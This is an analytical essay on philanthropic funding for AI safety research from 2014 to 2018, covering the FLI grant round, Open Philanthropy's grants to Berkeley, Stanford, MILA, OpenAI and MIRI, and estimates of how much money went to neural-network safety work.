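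In the formal verification group, Alex Aiken of Stanford planned to write programs that update beliefs based on evidence, with proofs that they obey the laws of probability. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge planned to build software agents that reason about modifying themselves, using partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle that had existed only on paper.

In value learning, a system tries to work out what people want, usually by observing what they do. Stuart Russell of Berkeley received $342,727, the largest award to a single research project, for a mathematical framework in which a machine and a person cooperate toward a goal that only the person knows. Other projects in this group aimed to write values into a system at least partly by hand, such as Daniel Weld's project on programs that plan within ethical limits.

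More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to one policy centre, the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence under Nick Bostrom. The centre received over six times as much as the three neural-network projects combined. The outreach awards paid for workshops, a one-day summit on AI and the future of work, reasoning courses for AI students and a summer programme for gifted high school students. The four technical groups together received 56.8%, so most of the money went to technical research, as CSER had said it would.

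### How much the neural-network share depends on the borderline cases

The plans for all three projects included neural networks, but the definition of a safety experiment also requires a stated aim of preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Herd's project clearly meets this requirement, because he asked what might happen if somebody built a very capable system with brain-like motives. Li's abstract mentions robots making dangerous movements but not advanced AI, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude Li's project.

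Several projects in the second group could have involved neural networks, although the researchers didn't say so. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne came closest to mentioning them. He planned software to find weaknesses in learning systems in general by automatic differentiation, a technique that researchers also use to train neural networks. Dietterich, Percy Liang and Ziebart proposed methods for machine learning broadly, which they could have tested on neural networks or on much simpler models. Parkes and Weld both mentioned reinforcement learning, and Weld referred to Atari-playing programs, which by then often used deep networks.

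| Projects counted as neural-network research | Awards | Sum | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd and Sotala only | 2 | $118,400 | 1.8% |
| Herd, Sotala and Li | 3 | $240,042 | 3.6% |
| The same three and Rubinstein | 4 | $338,574 | 5.0% |
| Also Dietterich, Liang and Ziebart | 7 | $927,981 | 13.8% |
| Also Parkes and Weld | 9 | $1,327,981 | 19.8% |

The last two rows assume that these projects spent all their money on neural networks. That is very unlikely, because their abstracts give no sign that neural networks were the main interest. A share between 2% and 5% is more plausible. Bostrom's centre is large enough to change the result by itself, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre's work as both policy and technical research. If a tenth of the centre's budget had gone to neural-network experiments, the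 share would have risen from 3.6% to 5.8%, but the centre's abstract is entirely about policy.

Other borderline cases don't change the neural-network share. For example, Stefano Ermon of Stanford wanted to give each probabilistic calculation a certificate of its accuracy, so his $250,000 grant could equally count as formal verification.

FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential, so it is hard to know whether the share was low because few people proposed neural-network projects or because the reviewers turned them down. GiveWell agrees that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented". The reason it suggests is that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages of the competition, possibly because the grants were too small to justify a long application. Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask these applicants why they withdrew. If GiveWell is right,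 larger grants would have produced more work on neural networks, but by machine-learning researchers who were new to safety.

The MIRI and FHI proposals are better evidence about the early researchers. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein received $250,000 to build toy models of AI systems that accept correction and to look for formal foundations for well-behaved agents. FHI's Owain Evans received $227,212 for algorithms that infer what people want from their choices, even when they procrastinate or plan badly. He intended to test the algorithms on real data, but his abstract does not mention neural networks. Both institutes were applying for new money in an open competition and could have requested it to train networks. Applicants adapt their proposals to the reviewers, but a panel of AI experts would probably not have penalized an interest in machine learning. This supports the framing explanation,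 although two proposals are a small sample.

### Why a typical grant came to about $60,000 a year

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) expresses some surprise at how little the projects cost. Many lasted three years on an average budget of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Across all 32 project grants (excluding the centre and the outreach awards), the mean was about $149,000 and the median about $130,000 for the whole period. Ten were below $100,000, the approximate minimum given in the call.

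FLI had pushed the budgets down. After the first stage, it told applicants by email that it expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and a significantly higher rate still for those costing $100,000. It asked them to do whatever they could to cut their costs. First-round reviewers had suggested this after seeing many good applications, because they preferred many small projects to a few big ones.

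FLI also argued that its money would go further than a federal grant because it let universities take at most 15% for overheads, the shared costs of buildings and administration. If a university charges overheads as a percentage of the direct cost of research, a $60,000 grant at 15% leaves about $52,000 for the research itself. At a hypothetical rate of 60%, a group would need about $83,000 to have the same amount left. The awards were therefore worth somewhat more than they look, but even $83,000 a year pays for little more than one student.

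Because of how its funding was structured, FLI had to issue each multi-year award as a series of one-year grants. Some recipients found that this made it harder to plan and to get their universities to approve new staff. A professor with $60,000 and no certainty about the following year could pay for some summer salary, part of a student's time and a few computers. Outside the universities, Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

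Awards of this size could have paid for small neural-network experiments by a group that already had people and equipment, and Li's project cost less than the median award. But the awards were much less suitable for starting a new group, so the round was a poor test of what a machine-learning laboratory would have done with enough money to hire several people for safety work.

### Open Philanthropy's review of April 2017

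Open Philanthropy, which had made its grant mainly to help the field grow, reviewed the results a year and a half into the projects. To give a rough indication of how many researchers the round had reached, it cited FLI's totals of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that recipients had organised or taken part in. FLI counted both generously. Its published selection also has 43 entries, presumably the same ones, but includes working papers and technical reports, one of them from 2013. Its list of workshops and talks includes Peter Asaro's appearances at blockchain workshops in Hong Kong and Sydney. None of the 43 titles mentions neural networks or deep learning.

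Daniel Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He found nine others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly if FLI had not, and thought they were unlikely to have happened without the FLI grants. In the review, he was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects. He thought some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway, and that Open Philanthropy would probably not have wanted to fund any of the six itself.

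Eight more awards went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients somewhat likely to have done similar work without the money. The last two awards in its breakdown funded a reasoning course by the Center for Applied Rationality and the summer programme for high school students. Open Philanthropy had since supported both organisers with separate grants. If no project belongs to two groups in the breakdown, the groups cover 29 of the 37 awards, and Open Philanthropy gave no verdict on the other eight in its review.

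About eight projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its $1,186,000 works out to $148,250 per project for eight projects, almost exactly the mean project grant. But FLI might have funded some of these projects anyway by giving less to others. According to the projects' first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

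Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection. Amodei argued for sending 11 proposals to the second stage, and ten of them went through. FLI eventually funded four of them, which Open Philanthropy believed would have dropped out without his support. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought the effect of taking part in the process was worth the money but was less sure it was worth the considerable time he spent on it.

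Some of the possible benefits were indirect. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford used FLI money to hold a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy considered the workshop useful for building the field. Russell persuaded the NSF to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals, although the NSF's contact with him may have come from the open letter rather than the grants. The review also mentions an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, as possibly related, but gives no evidence that FLI's grants caused it.

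The review could not measure what would have happened without the grants. It did not follow FLI's rejected applicants, who were the most natural comparison group. Most of the projects still had a year or more to run, and Open Philanthropy had not evaluated them in depth and had low confidence in its judgements of them. The review mostly avoids naming projects, to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the neural-network projects were among the best four. The reviewers were not independent. Dewey had helped FLI run the round, Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and FLI's staff read the review before publication.

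### How much of the work was relabelled?

Open Philanthropy became somewhat more concerned about relabelling, though it gave no examples and did not estimate how common it was. In 2015 it had already thought it fairly likely that some of the projects could have found funding elsewhere.

The conditions of the round probably encouraged researchers to relabel existing work as AI safety. An award too small to pay for a new student is most useful to somebody who already has a student working on a related problem. The subject was also new, and the call accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be important first steps toward long-term solutions. Many computer scientists could say that about research they were already doing.

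FLI's list of publications suggests that some of the projects began before they were funded. The 2013 report on self-improving systems appeared two years before the first payment. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer presented a paper on machine-checkable proofs in January 2016, less than five months after most of the projects began, and at least four other technical papers appeared at a large AI conference the following month. Conferences review papers before accepting them, so much of this work was probably under way when the money arrived. Titles such as *Closing the gap between short and long xors for model counting* could belong to ordinary computer science research.

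However, continuing earlier work is not always relabelling. Ermon had promised better methods of probabilistic inference with guarantees of accuracy, and his group's papers were on that subject. The guarantees might matter for safety even if he would have pursued them without FLI. Some recipients also said the money let them do something new. Dietterich told Kumar that his grant would launch research on "unknown unknowns", and Francesca Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding. Both statements appeared in FLI's press release, where recipients were unlikely to say otherwise.

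So few of the projects involved neural networks that relabelling in this round could have added very little to the number of neural-network safety experiments. Li's project is the most open to suspicion of relabelling, because computer-vision researchers had their own reasons to want reliable confidence estimates. Russell's and Fallenstein's are among the least suspect, because both started from the question of how to align a highly capable system with human interests. The full proposals would be the most useful evidence for the cases in between, because FLI required each applicant to explain how the project fitted into their current research and to list all their other present and pending funding.

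## What did Open Philanthropy fund from 2015 to 2018, and on what terms?

Open Philanthropy's own grants were much larger than the ones it had helped the Future of Life Institute (FLI) make. Between August 2016 and October 2017 it promised four university groups a combined $2.4 million a year. It also promised $10 million a year to OpenAI, a non-profit AI research company founded in 2015, without requiring it to spend the money on safety. From late 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more per year than any one of the university groups, although it remained sceptical of MIRI's research.

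### How AI became a priority

Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015, when it added $1,186,000 to FLI's round. In May 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2016), announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year. He was mainly concerned with what he called transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

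In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's usual criteria to AI. A cause had to be important, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that more work could make a difference. He considered AI important because he was fairly confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%. He thought somebody might misuse such a system, or it might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. His rough impression was that catastrophic accidents were not very likely overall, but he thought they mattered anyway because the stakes were so high.

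He considered the cause neglected because few organisations worked on it, and few of their staff had much experience with mainstream machine learning. Large private donors were also scarce. Elon Musk, who had paid for most of the FLI round, was by then putting his time and a good deal of money into OpenAI.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether AI safety work was tractable. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that current technical work would be irrelevant. By 2016 he had changed his mind, partly because he thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and partly because conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing.

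A large funder had therefore hesitated because of a belief about the problem. This makes the budget and framing explanations harder to separate, because funding depended partly on how funders saw the problem. If progress in machine learning helped change Karnofsky's mind, it may also have changed the minds of researchers who never received a grant from him.

In the announcement, Open Philanthropy committed staff time more than money. Karnofsky said that senior staff time was scarcer than funding, and he was not sure Open Philanthropy would find any very large grants to make in 2016. He saw relatively few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend quickly. Before making other grants, Open Philanthropy would have to get to know researchers and work out with its technical advisers which problems mattered most.

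Open Philanthropy had already asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, trying especially hard to include likely critics, and had spoken to 25 of them. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers who it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 were probably friendlier to the idea than the field as a whole. Karnofsky also acknowledged that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views.

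### The grants to the end of 2018

The table lists the main grants. The dates and sums come from the funders' own pages, including Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. The last column gives each award divided by its length in years. A dash marks a grant with no clear period, and the FLI figure assumes its projects took the full three years.

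| Date | Recipient | Award | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for its grants round | $1,186,000 | up to 3 | $395,333 |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1,111,110 |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 | $10,000,000 |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | – | – |
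| March 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford (planning grant) | $25,000 | – | – |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 | $334,400 |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | 4 | $600,000 |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 | $362,504 |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1,250,000 |
| June 2018 | MIRI, for retraining programmers | $150,000 | – | – |

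These grants add up to $48.3 million, 62% of which went to OpenAI. The table includes all but about $4 million of the AI grants that Karnofsky reported for 2016 and 2017. He counted about $11 million for 2016 in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* and about $40 million for 2017 in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*.

Karnofsky's yearly totals don't match the award dates. He counted the Montreal grant and the first grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2016, while the funders' pages date both to 2017. Moving them to 2017 would reduce the 2016 total by about 40%. His totals cover recommendations, which Open Philanthropy often took months to turn into finished grants, so recipients could wait months after its decision before they had any money to spend.

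The table leaves out several smaller grants. Open Philanthropy supported AI Impacts in December 2016 and later renewed that support with $100,000 over two years. MIRI (2016) mentions a grant to the economist Robin Hanson. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $100,000 in 2017 and $250,000 in 2018 for general support, but classed both grants under global catastrophic risks instead of AI.

The table has little for 2018 because the biggest awards that year were mostly for work other than technical safety research. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the largest AI recommendation was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. FHI's £13.3 million award also dates from 2018, and FHI spent most of its larger budget on subjects other than technical safety research.

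### What the four university groups planned to do

The annualised value of the four academic grants is

$1,111,110 + $600,000 + $362,504 + $334,400 = $2,408,014

All four grants were running by late 2017. If each paid out evenly, together they provided $2.4 million a year from then until 2020 or 2021. OpenAI received $10 million a year, 4.2 times as much.

The largest of the four grants paid for the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell at Berkeley, with collaborators at Cornell and the University of Michigan. The grant probably made the centre possible, because Russell did not plan to announce it without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy listed topics the centre might study, including inverse reinforcement learning (a form of value learning) from sources such as text and video, and how to give a system goals that involve terms nobody can define completely,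 such as "health". The centre might also study how inconsistency and limited reasoning affect human values, and what an ideal value system would look like. Some of this work could involve neural networks, but much of it could be mathematics or philosophy.

Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety an accepted part of AI research. It also expected the centre to attract newcomers and give existing researchers more time for the subject. It had the impression from past philanthropy that successful attempts to build a new field very commonly included new academic centres. It forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its advisers. That spending was nearly twice the annual value of the grant, so the centre would also need other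 money to meet the forecast.

Percy Liang of Stanford had already received an FLI award. Open Philanthropy first gave him $25,000 so he could spend time discussing a larger grant, and two months later it awarded him $1,337,600. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the project from July 2017 to July 2021, and the grant would also support about three graduate students.

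Liang's proposal was the most clearly about machine learning as people practised it in 2017. He intended to choose among four topics:

- defending learning systems against adversarial attacks
- verifying that programmers have implemented a learning system correctly
- building systems that know when they are uncertain
- letting people specify goals and rewards in ordinary language, through dialogue

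He thought researchers could check their progress on these topics by experiment. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, although it would be much harder to tell whether they had helped.

Open Philanthropy considered the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a university laboratory led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best in deep learning. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) lists $1.6 million for Bengio's group and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. The professors said how much they could use productively each year, and Open Philanthropy granted the full amount.

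Bengio had suggested several lines of safety research. Open Philanthropy said that some seemed quite likely to be valuable and that it had reservations about others, but it did not say what they were. It was more interested in his students, because many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies, and those who became interested in safety there might take that interest with them.

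Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan planned to study how robots misbehave, subtly or obviously, when their designers give them the wrong objective. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, each professor would spend about 20% of their time on the project for four years, with help from four graduate students. Dragan was also one of Russell's collaborators at the new centre, so the four groups overlapped somewhat.

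### How much freedom the researchers had

Open Philanthropy did not require any of the groups to follow a fixed agenda. It disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but decided not to restrict his choices and to keep discussing the question while he worked. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, had doubted one line of research, but Liang had already persuaded him that it was likely to be useful. Levine and Dragan could adjust their focus during the grant, and Bengio could spend his grant on whatever safety projects seemed most promising.

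Open Philanthropy kept some influence through regular contact and the prospect of renewal. It planned to get a detailed update from Liang about every six months and possibly talk to him informally every month. It told MILA it would probably not renew the grant if Bengio spent half or more of the money on research directions it did not find particularly promising. In a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey said Open Philanthropy took this hands-on approach because its interests were a little unusual and hard to communicate.

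The grants to Liang and to Levine and Dragan totaled about $697,000 a year and supported around seven students and a fifth of three professors' time. Dividing the full amount by the number of students gives roughly $100,000 a year per student. Each grant could support a small group for several years, which few of FLI's awards could do.

The grants also went to groups whose research was much closer to neural networks. The Liang and MILA grants account for 39% of the four groups' annual funding, compared with 3.6% for the neural-network projects in the FLI round. However, the 39% is based on the kind of research the groups did, while the FLI figure is based on what applicants had proposed. Liang could have spent part of his grant on simpler models, and Levine and Dragan may well have used neural networks in their robots.

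The freedom that Open Philanthropy gave the professors meant they could relabel their existing research as safety work. Adversarial attacks were already a fashionable subject in 2017, and somebody would have studied them whatever Open Philanthropy did. After a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, Dewey reported that the academics were exploring ideas closely related to their earlier fields, but from an angle closer to what he thought the alignment of advanced AI might require. His description could fit either a real change of direction or the same research with a new introduction. Open Philanthropy talked with its grantees often, which probably made it harder for them to only relabel their work than it had been in the FLI round.

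Dewey thought a technical research field was easier to build than a field of AI strategy, because universities already had people with the right skills. He wanted professors to take on students, and students to find professors and workshops, and each depended on the others. But he also said researchers needed sufficiently capable AI systems to do much of the safety research. If he was right, the same grants would have funded fewer useful experiments ten years earlier.

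Until 2018, Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors. That year it began to pay PhD students directly, with fellowships that Dewey had described as an experiment. Open Philanthropy said that one fellow, Ruth Fong at Oxford, was interested in understanding and improving the internal representations of deep neural networks.

### Later grants to the same groups

Open Philanthropy supported all four groups again in some form. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the renewal for Russell's centre as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure Good Ventures updated in April 2024. That is $2.39 million a year, more than twice the annual amount of the original grant and almost as much as the annual total of the four original academic grants.

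Open Philanthropy says it renewed Liang's grant for $1.5 million over three years, raising his annual funding by about half. It also gave Mila, the Montreal institute, $2 million over two years for AI safety research, or $1 million a year, up from $600,000 a year. Levine and Dragan's project had a less direct follow-up, a later grant of $775,000 to Dragan's InterACT laboratory, which works on getting AI agents to cooperate with people.

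A renewal is weaker evidence of a grant's success than a published evaluation. Open Philanthropy had said it would judge Liang's first grant by its advisers' opinion of his work, his plans, and how many students he brought into the field. The renewal suggests that he did reasonably well by these criteria. But Open Philanthropy had been optimistic about renewing from the start, and thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that Liang found the subject a poor fit for him or his students. The renewal is therefore better evidence that he stayed interested than that his research succeeded.

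Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants' overall impact in 2017 and might later publish a summary. Most of the grants were less than two years old then, so the review could hardly have measured much of their effect on research. A year earlier he had written that he could not point to any tangible impact from the grants and that he saw the cause as having a very long time horizon.

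### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership, with $30 million in general support over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

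Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from the work its money paid for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with much more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risks. A funder with a seat on the board could affect how OpenAI handled safety. Open Philanthropy also believed that safety research would need a place inside the companies doing the most advanced work, especially if they pulled ahead of the universities.

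Open Philanthropy admitted that the size of its grant to OpenAI would surprise some readers and said that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking. One practical reason for the difference was that Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had enough other income to receive $10 million a year without becoming too dependent on it.

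The $30 million grant to OpenAI is a poor measure of spending on safety. It was general support, which OpenAI could use for any of its work, and in early 2017 most of that work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. If all the money from the academic grants went to safety research, OpenAI would have had to spend 24% of its grant on safety to match them. Outsiders cannot trace which projects the grant paid for, because general support goes into the same budget as OpenAI's other money. Even a careful account of OpenAI's safety spending would not show how much of it depended on the grant.

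The two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. It had also said that it relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two leading organisations of their kind. Its judgement was therefore hardly independent, though somebody with no ties to OpenAI might have reached the same view.

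### Its technical advisers and their doubts about MIRI

Amodei and Christiano were two of the four advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI's research in 2016. The others were Christopher Olah of Google Brain, a machine-learning laboratory at Google, and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. All four co-wrote the experimental agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others. MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work related to that paper.

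Open Philanthropy's preferences were similar. In his 2017 talk, Dewey gave priority to reward learning and reliability. Reward learning means getting a system to learn a task by interacting with people, so that it refines its estimate of what they want and acts cautiously when that estimate is uncertain. Reliability means keeping a system from behaving very differently in situations it did not encounter in training. Dewey also asked whether proposed work would be useful if AI with roughly human-level abilities arrived within about 20 years.

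MIRI's theoretical research did badly by these standards. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to choose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Two advisers reviewed each of the four that had been written up, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

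The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. Reviewers found most of the results technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a computer system can reason about programs like itself. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it.

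Some features of the review may have counted against MIRI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, so it asked for work that favoured newer staff and may have missed some of MIRI's better results. Few people had the background to judge the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. MIRI had also predicted that the work would probably not impress the reviewers without much more discussion than they had time for.

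MIRI replied that the criticisms were reasonable, but it disagreed about two of the papers. It said they had led directly to its theory of logical induction, which it had not yet published and considered a more significant result. MIRI took this as a sign that the papers had been important steps, but said it might have explained them badly.

Because of the review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy made the smaller grant partly because its judgement of the research might be wrong, partly to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and partly to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

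MIRI could have grown faster in 2016 if Open Philanthropy, its main potential funder, had liked its research more. The extra hires would probably have worked mostly on theory, because half of the team still did and the new machine-learning agenda had barely begun. Open Philanthropy was also not confident that MIRI would do well on the new agenda. Only one staff member, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning, and MIRI might have less of an advantage in work that other researchers could also do. Open Philanthropy's doubts about theory therefore limited MIRI's budget, but nothing suggests that a small budget kept MIRI from working on neural networks.

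In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its next grant, which was much larger and did not depend on any move toward experiments. It was worth $3.75 million over three years, and the yearly amount of $1.25 million was close to what Open Philanthropy had refused the year before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives as one main reason a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a big grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

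Open Philanthropy still doubted the value of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a better case that the work might be extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. In 2019, it added $2,652,500 over two years. It saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before.

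## How much did total spending rise, and how far can the totals be trusted?

Spending on AI safety rose from about $1.75 million in 2014 to about $6.56 million in 2016, and roughly a quarter of the 2016 money went to work on neural networks. Nearly all of that neural-network money paid for about five researchers at three companies. The field-wide totals are probably accurate to within about 25%. The neural-network figure is much less certain because it is based on guesses about how many people at the companies worked on safety.

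### How Farquhar built his estimates

The figures come from a guest post that Sebastian Farquhar published for AI Impacts in February 2017. He tried to count money in the year people spent it. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field had pointed out to him. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the proportion. He left out mainstream computer science on subjects like verification and transparency.

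| Spending ($m) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and training in reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.06 |

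Farquhar gives a total of $10.5 million for 2017, but his entries add up to $10.06 million. The shares below use the lower figure because only it can be broken down by project.

He used three main methods. For MIRI he took the budgets it had published, and for FHI he relied on a conversation. For the 2015 Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants he applied one payout schedule to every award, with nothing spent in 2015 and 37% in 2016. For companies he estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety and multiplied it by $300,000 a year:

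company spending = full-time equivalents × $300,000

A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, or the same amount shared among several people. For example, Farquhar's entry for OpenAI in 2016 is $450,000 because he thought one person there might be working on safety full time and another half time.

Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. FLI-funded work accounts for about $2.3 million of the $4.81 million increase over the two years, companies for $1.6 million and MIRI's growth for $0.8 million.

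### How much went to neural networks

Farquhar's spreadsheet labels four programmes "Technical Deep RL", which means reinforcement learning with neural networks. This label is the closest his data come to a category for neural-network research.

| "Technical Deep RL" entries ($m) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
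| Google Brain | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 2.60 |
| Share of all spending | 0% | 21% | 25% | 26% |

The companies account for all of the money in 2015, $1.60 million of the $1.65 million in 2016 and $2.10 million of the forecast for 2017. The four programmes' share of technical research alone grew from 30% in 2015 to 35% in 2016, with 46% forecast for 2017.

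The label is a rough guide to what people did. It covers whole teams, including any theory they wrote. The entry for the Center for Human-Compatible AI describes its programme as inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers can study without a neural network. On the other hand, Farquhar labelled Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech only "Technical", although its title includes "deep network".

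Adding the borderline FLI projects raises the share only modestly, because each was small.

| What counts as neural-network research | 2016 ($m) | Share | 2017 forecast ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 1.60 | 24% | 2.10 | 21% |
| All four "Technical Deep RL" programmes | 1.65 | 25% | 2.60 | 26% |
| Also Herd, Li and Sotala | 1.75 | 27% | 2.68 | 27% |
| Also Rubinstein | 1.79 | 27% | 2.71 | 27% |
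| Also Dietterich, Liang and Ziebart | 2.00 | 30% | 2.89 | 29% |
| Also Parkes and Weld | 2.14 | 33% | 3.01 | 30% |

The last two rows probably overstate the share, since those researchers gave little sign that they would work mainly on neural networks. Even if every university project in Farquhar's technical category had been mainly about neural networks, the share in 2016 would have been 43%. In every version, universities and non-profits spent almost nothing on neural-network safety research in 2015, and the companies accounted for most of that spending in 2016.

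### Where the entries are reliable

MIRI's entries are the easiest to check. Farquhar lists $0.95 million for 2014, $1.65 million for 2015 and $1.75 million for 2016, and MIRI's tax returns match these to within about $10,000. He forecast $2.00 million for 2017, and MIRI spent $2.12 million.

However, he gave MIRI's FLI grant a separate entry of $90,000 in 2016. MIRI's total spending should already include that money, so he probably counted it twice. He also classified MIRI's entire budget as technical research, although MIRI reported spending only $1.15 million on research in 2016. That classification makes the field look more technical than it was, but doesn't affect the total.

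The entries for FLI's grants are reasonable as a group. They add up to about $2.3 million for 2016, compared with $2.5 million if the recipients had spent exactly 37% of the $6.7 million that FLI awarded. Three missing awards, to Peter Asaro, Heather Roff and Moshe Vardi, explain part of the gap. All three were for policy or outreach, so leaving them out does not affect the neural-network figures.

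The assumption that recipients spent nothing in 2015 is probably a little too strict. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) gives September 2015 as the planned start for most of the research projects. If everyone except Nick Bostrom's policy centre, which has its own entry for 2015, had started on time and spent evenly over three years, spending would be $0.58 million higher in 2015 and almost unchanged in 2016. Total spending would then have more than doubled in 2015 and risen by about two thirds in 2016, instead of roughly doubling each year. The three neural-network projects would together have spent only about $27,000 before 2016.

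The data also has small inconsistencies. The post mentions more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes, but the spreadsheet has 45 entries covering about 33 organisations. Farquhar also seems to have swapped the labels for ethics and outreach in the published breakdown. Neither problem changes the yearly totals, though the missing organisations might add to them if they spent any money.

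FLI paid for the research project behind the estimates. Farquhar credits FLI's grants with starting the growth in small technical projects in 2016, so his funder had an interest in one of his conclusions. But FLI's list of awards supports that conclusion, and he published his data for others to check.

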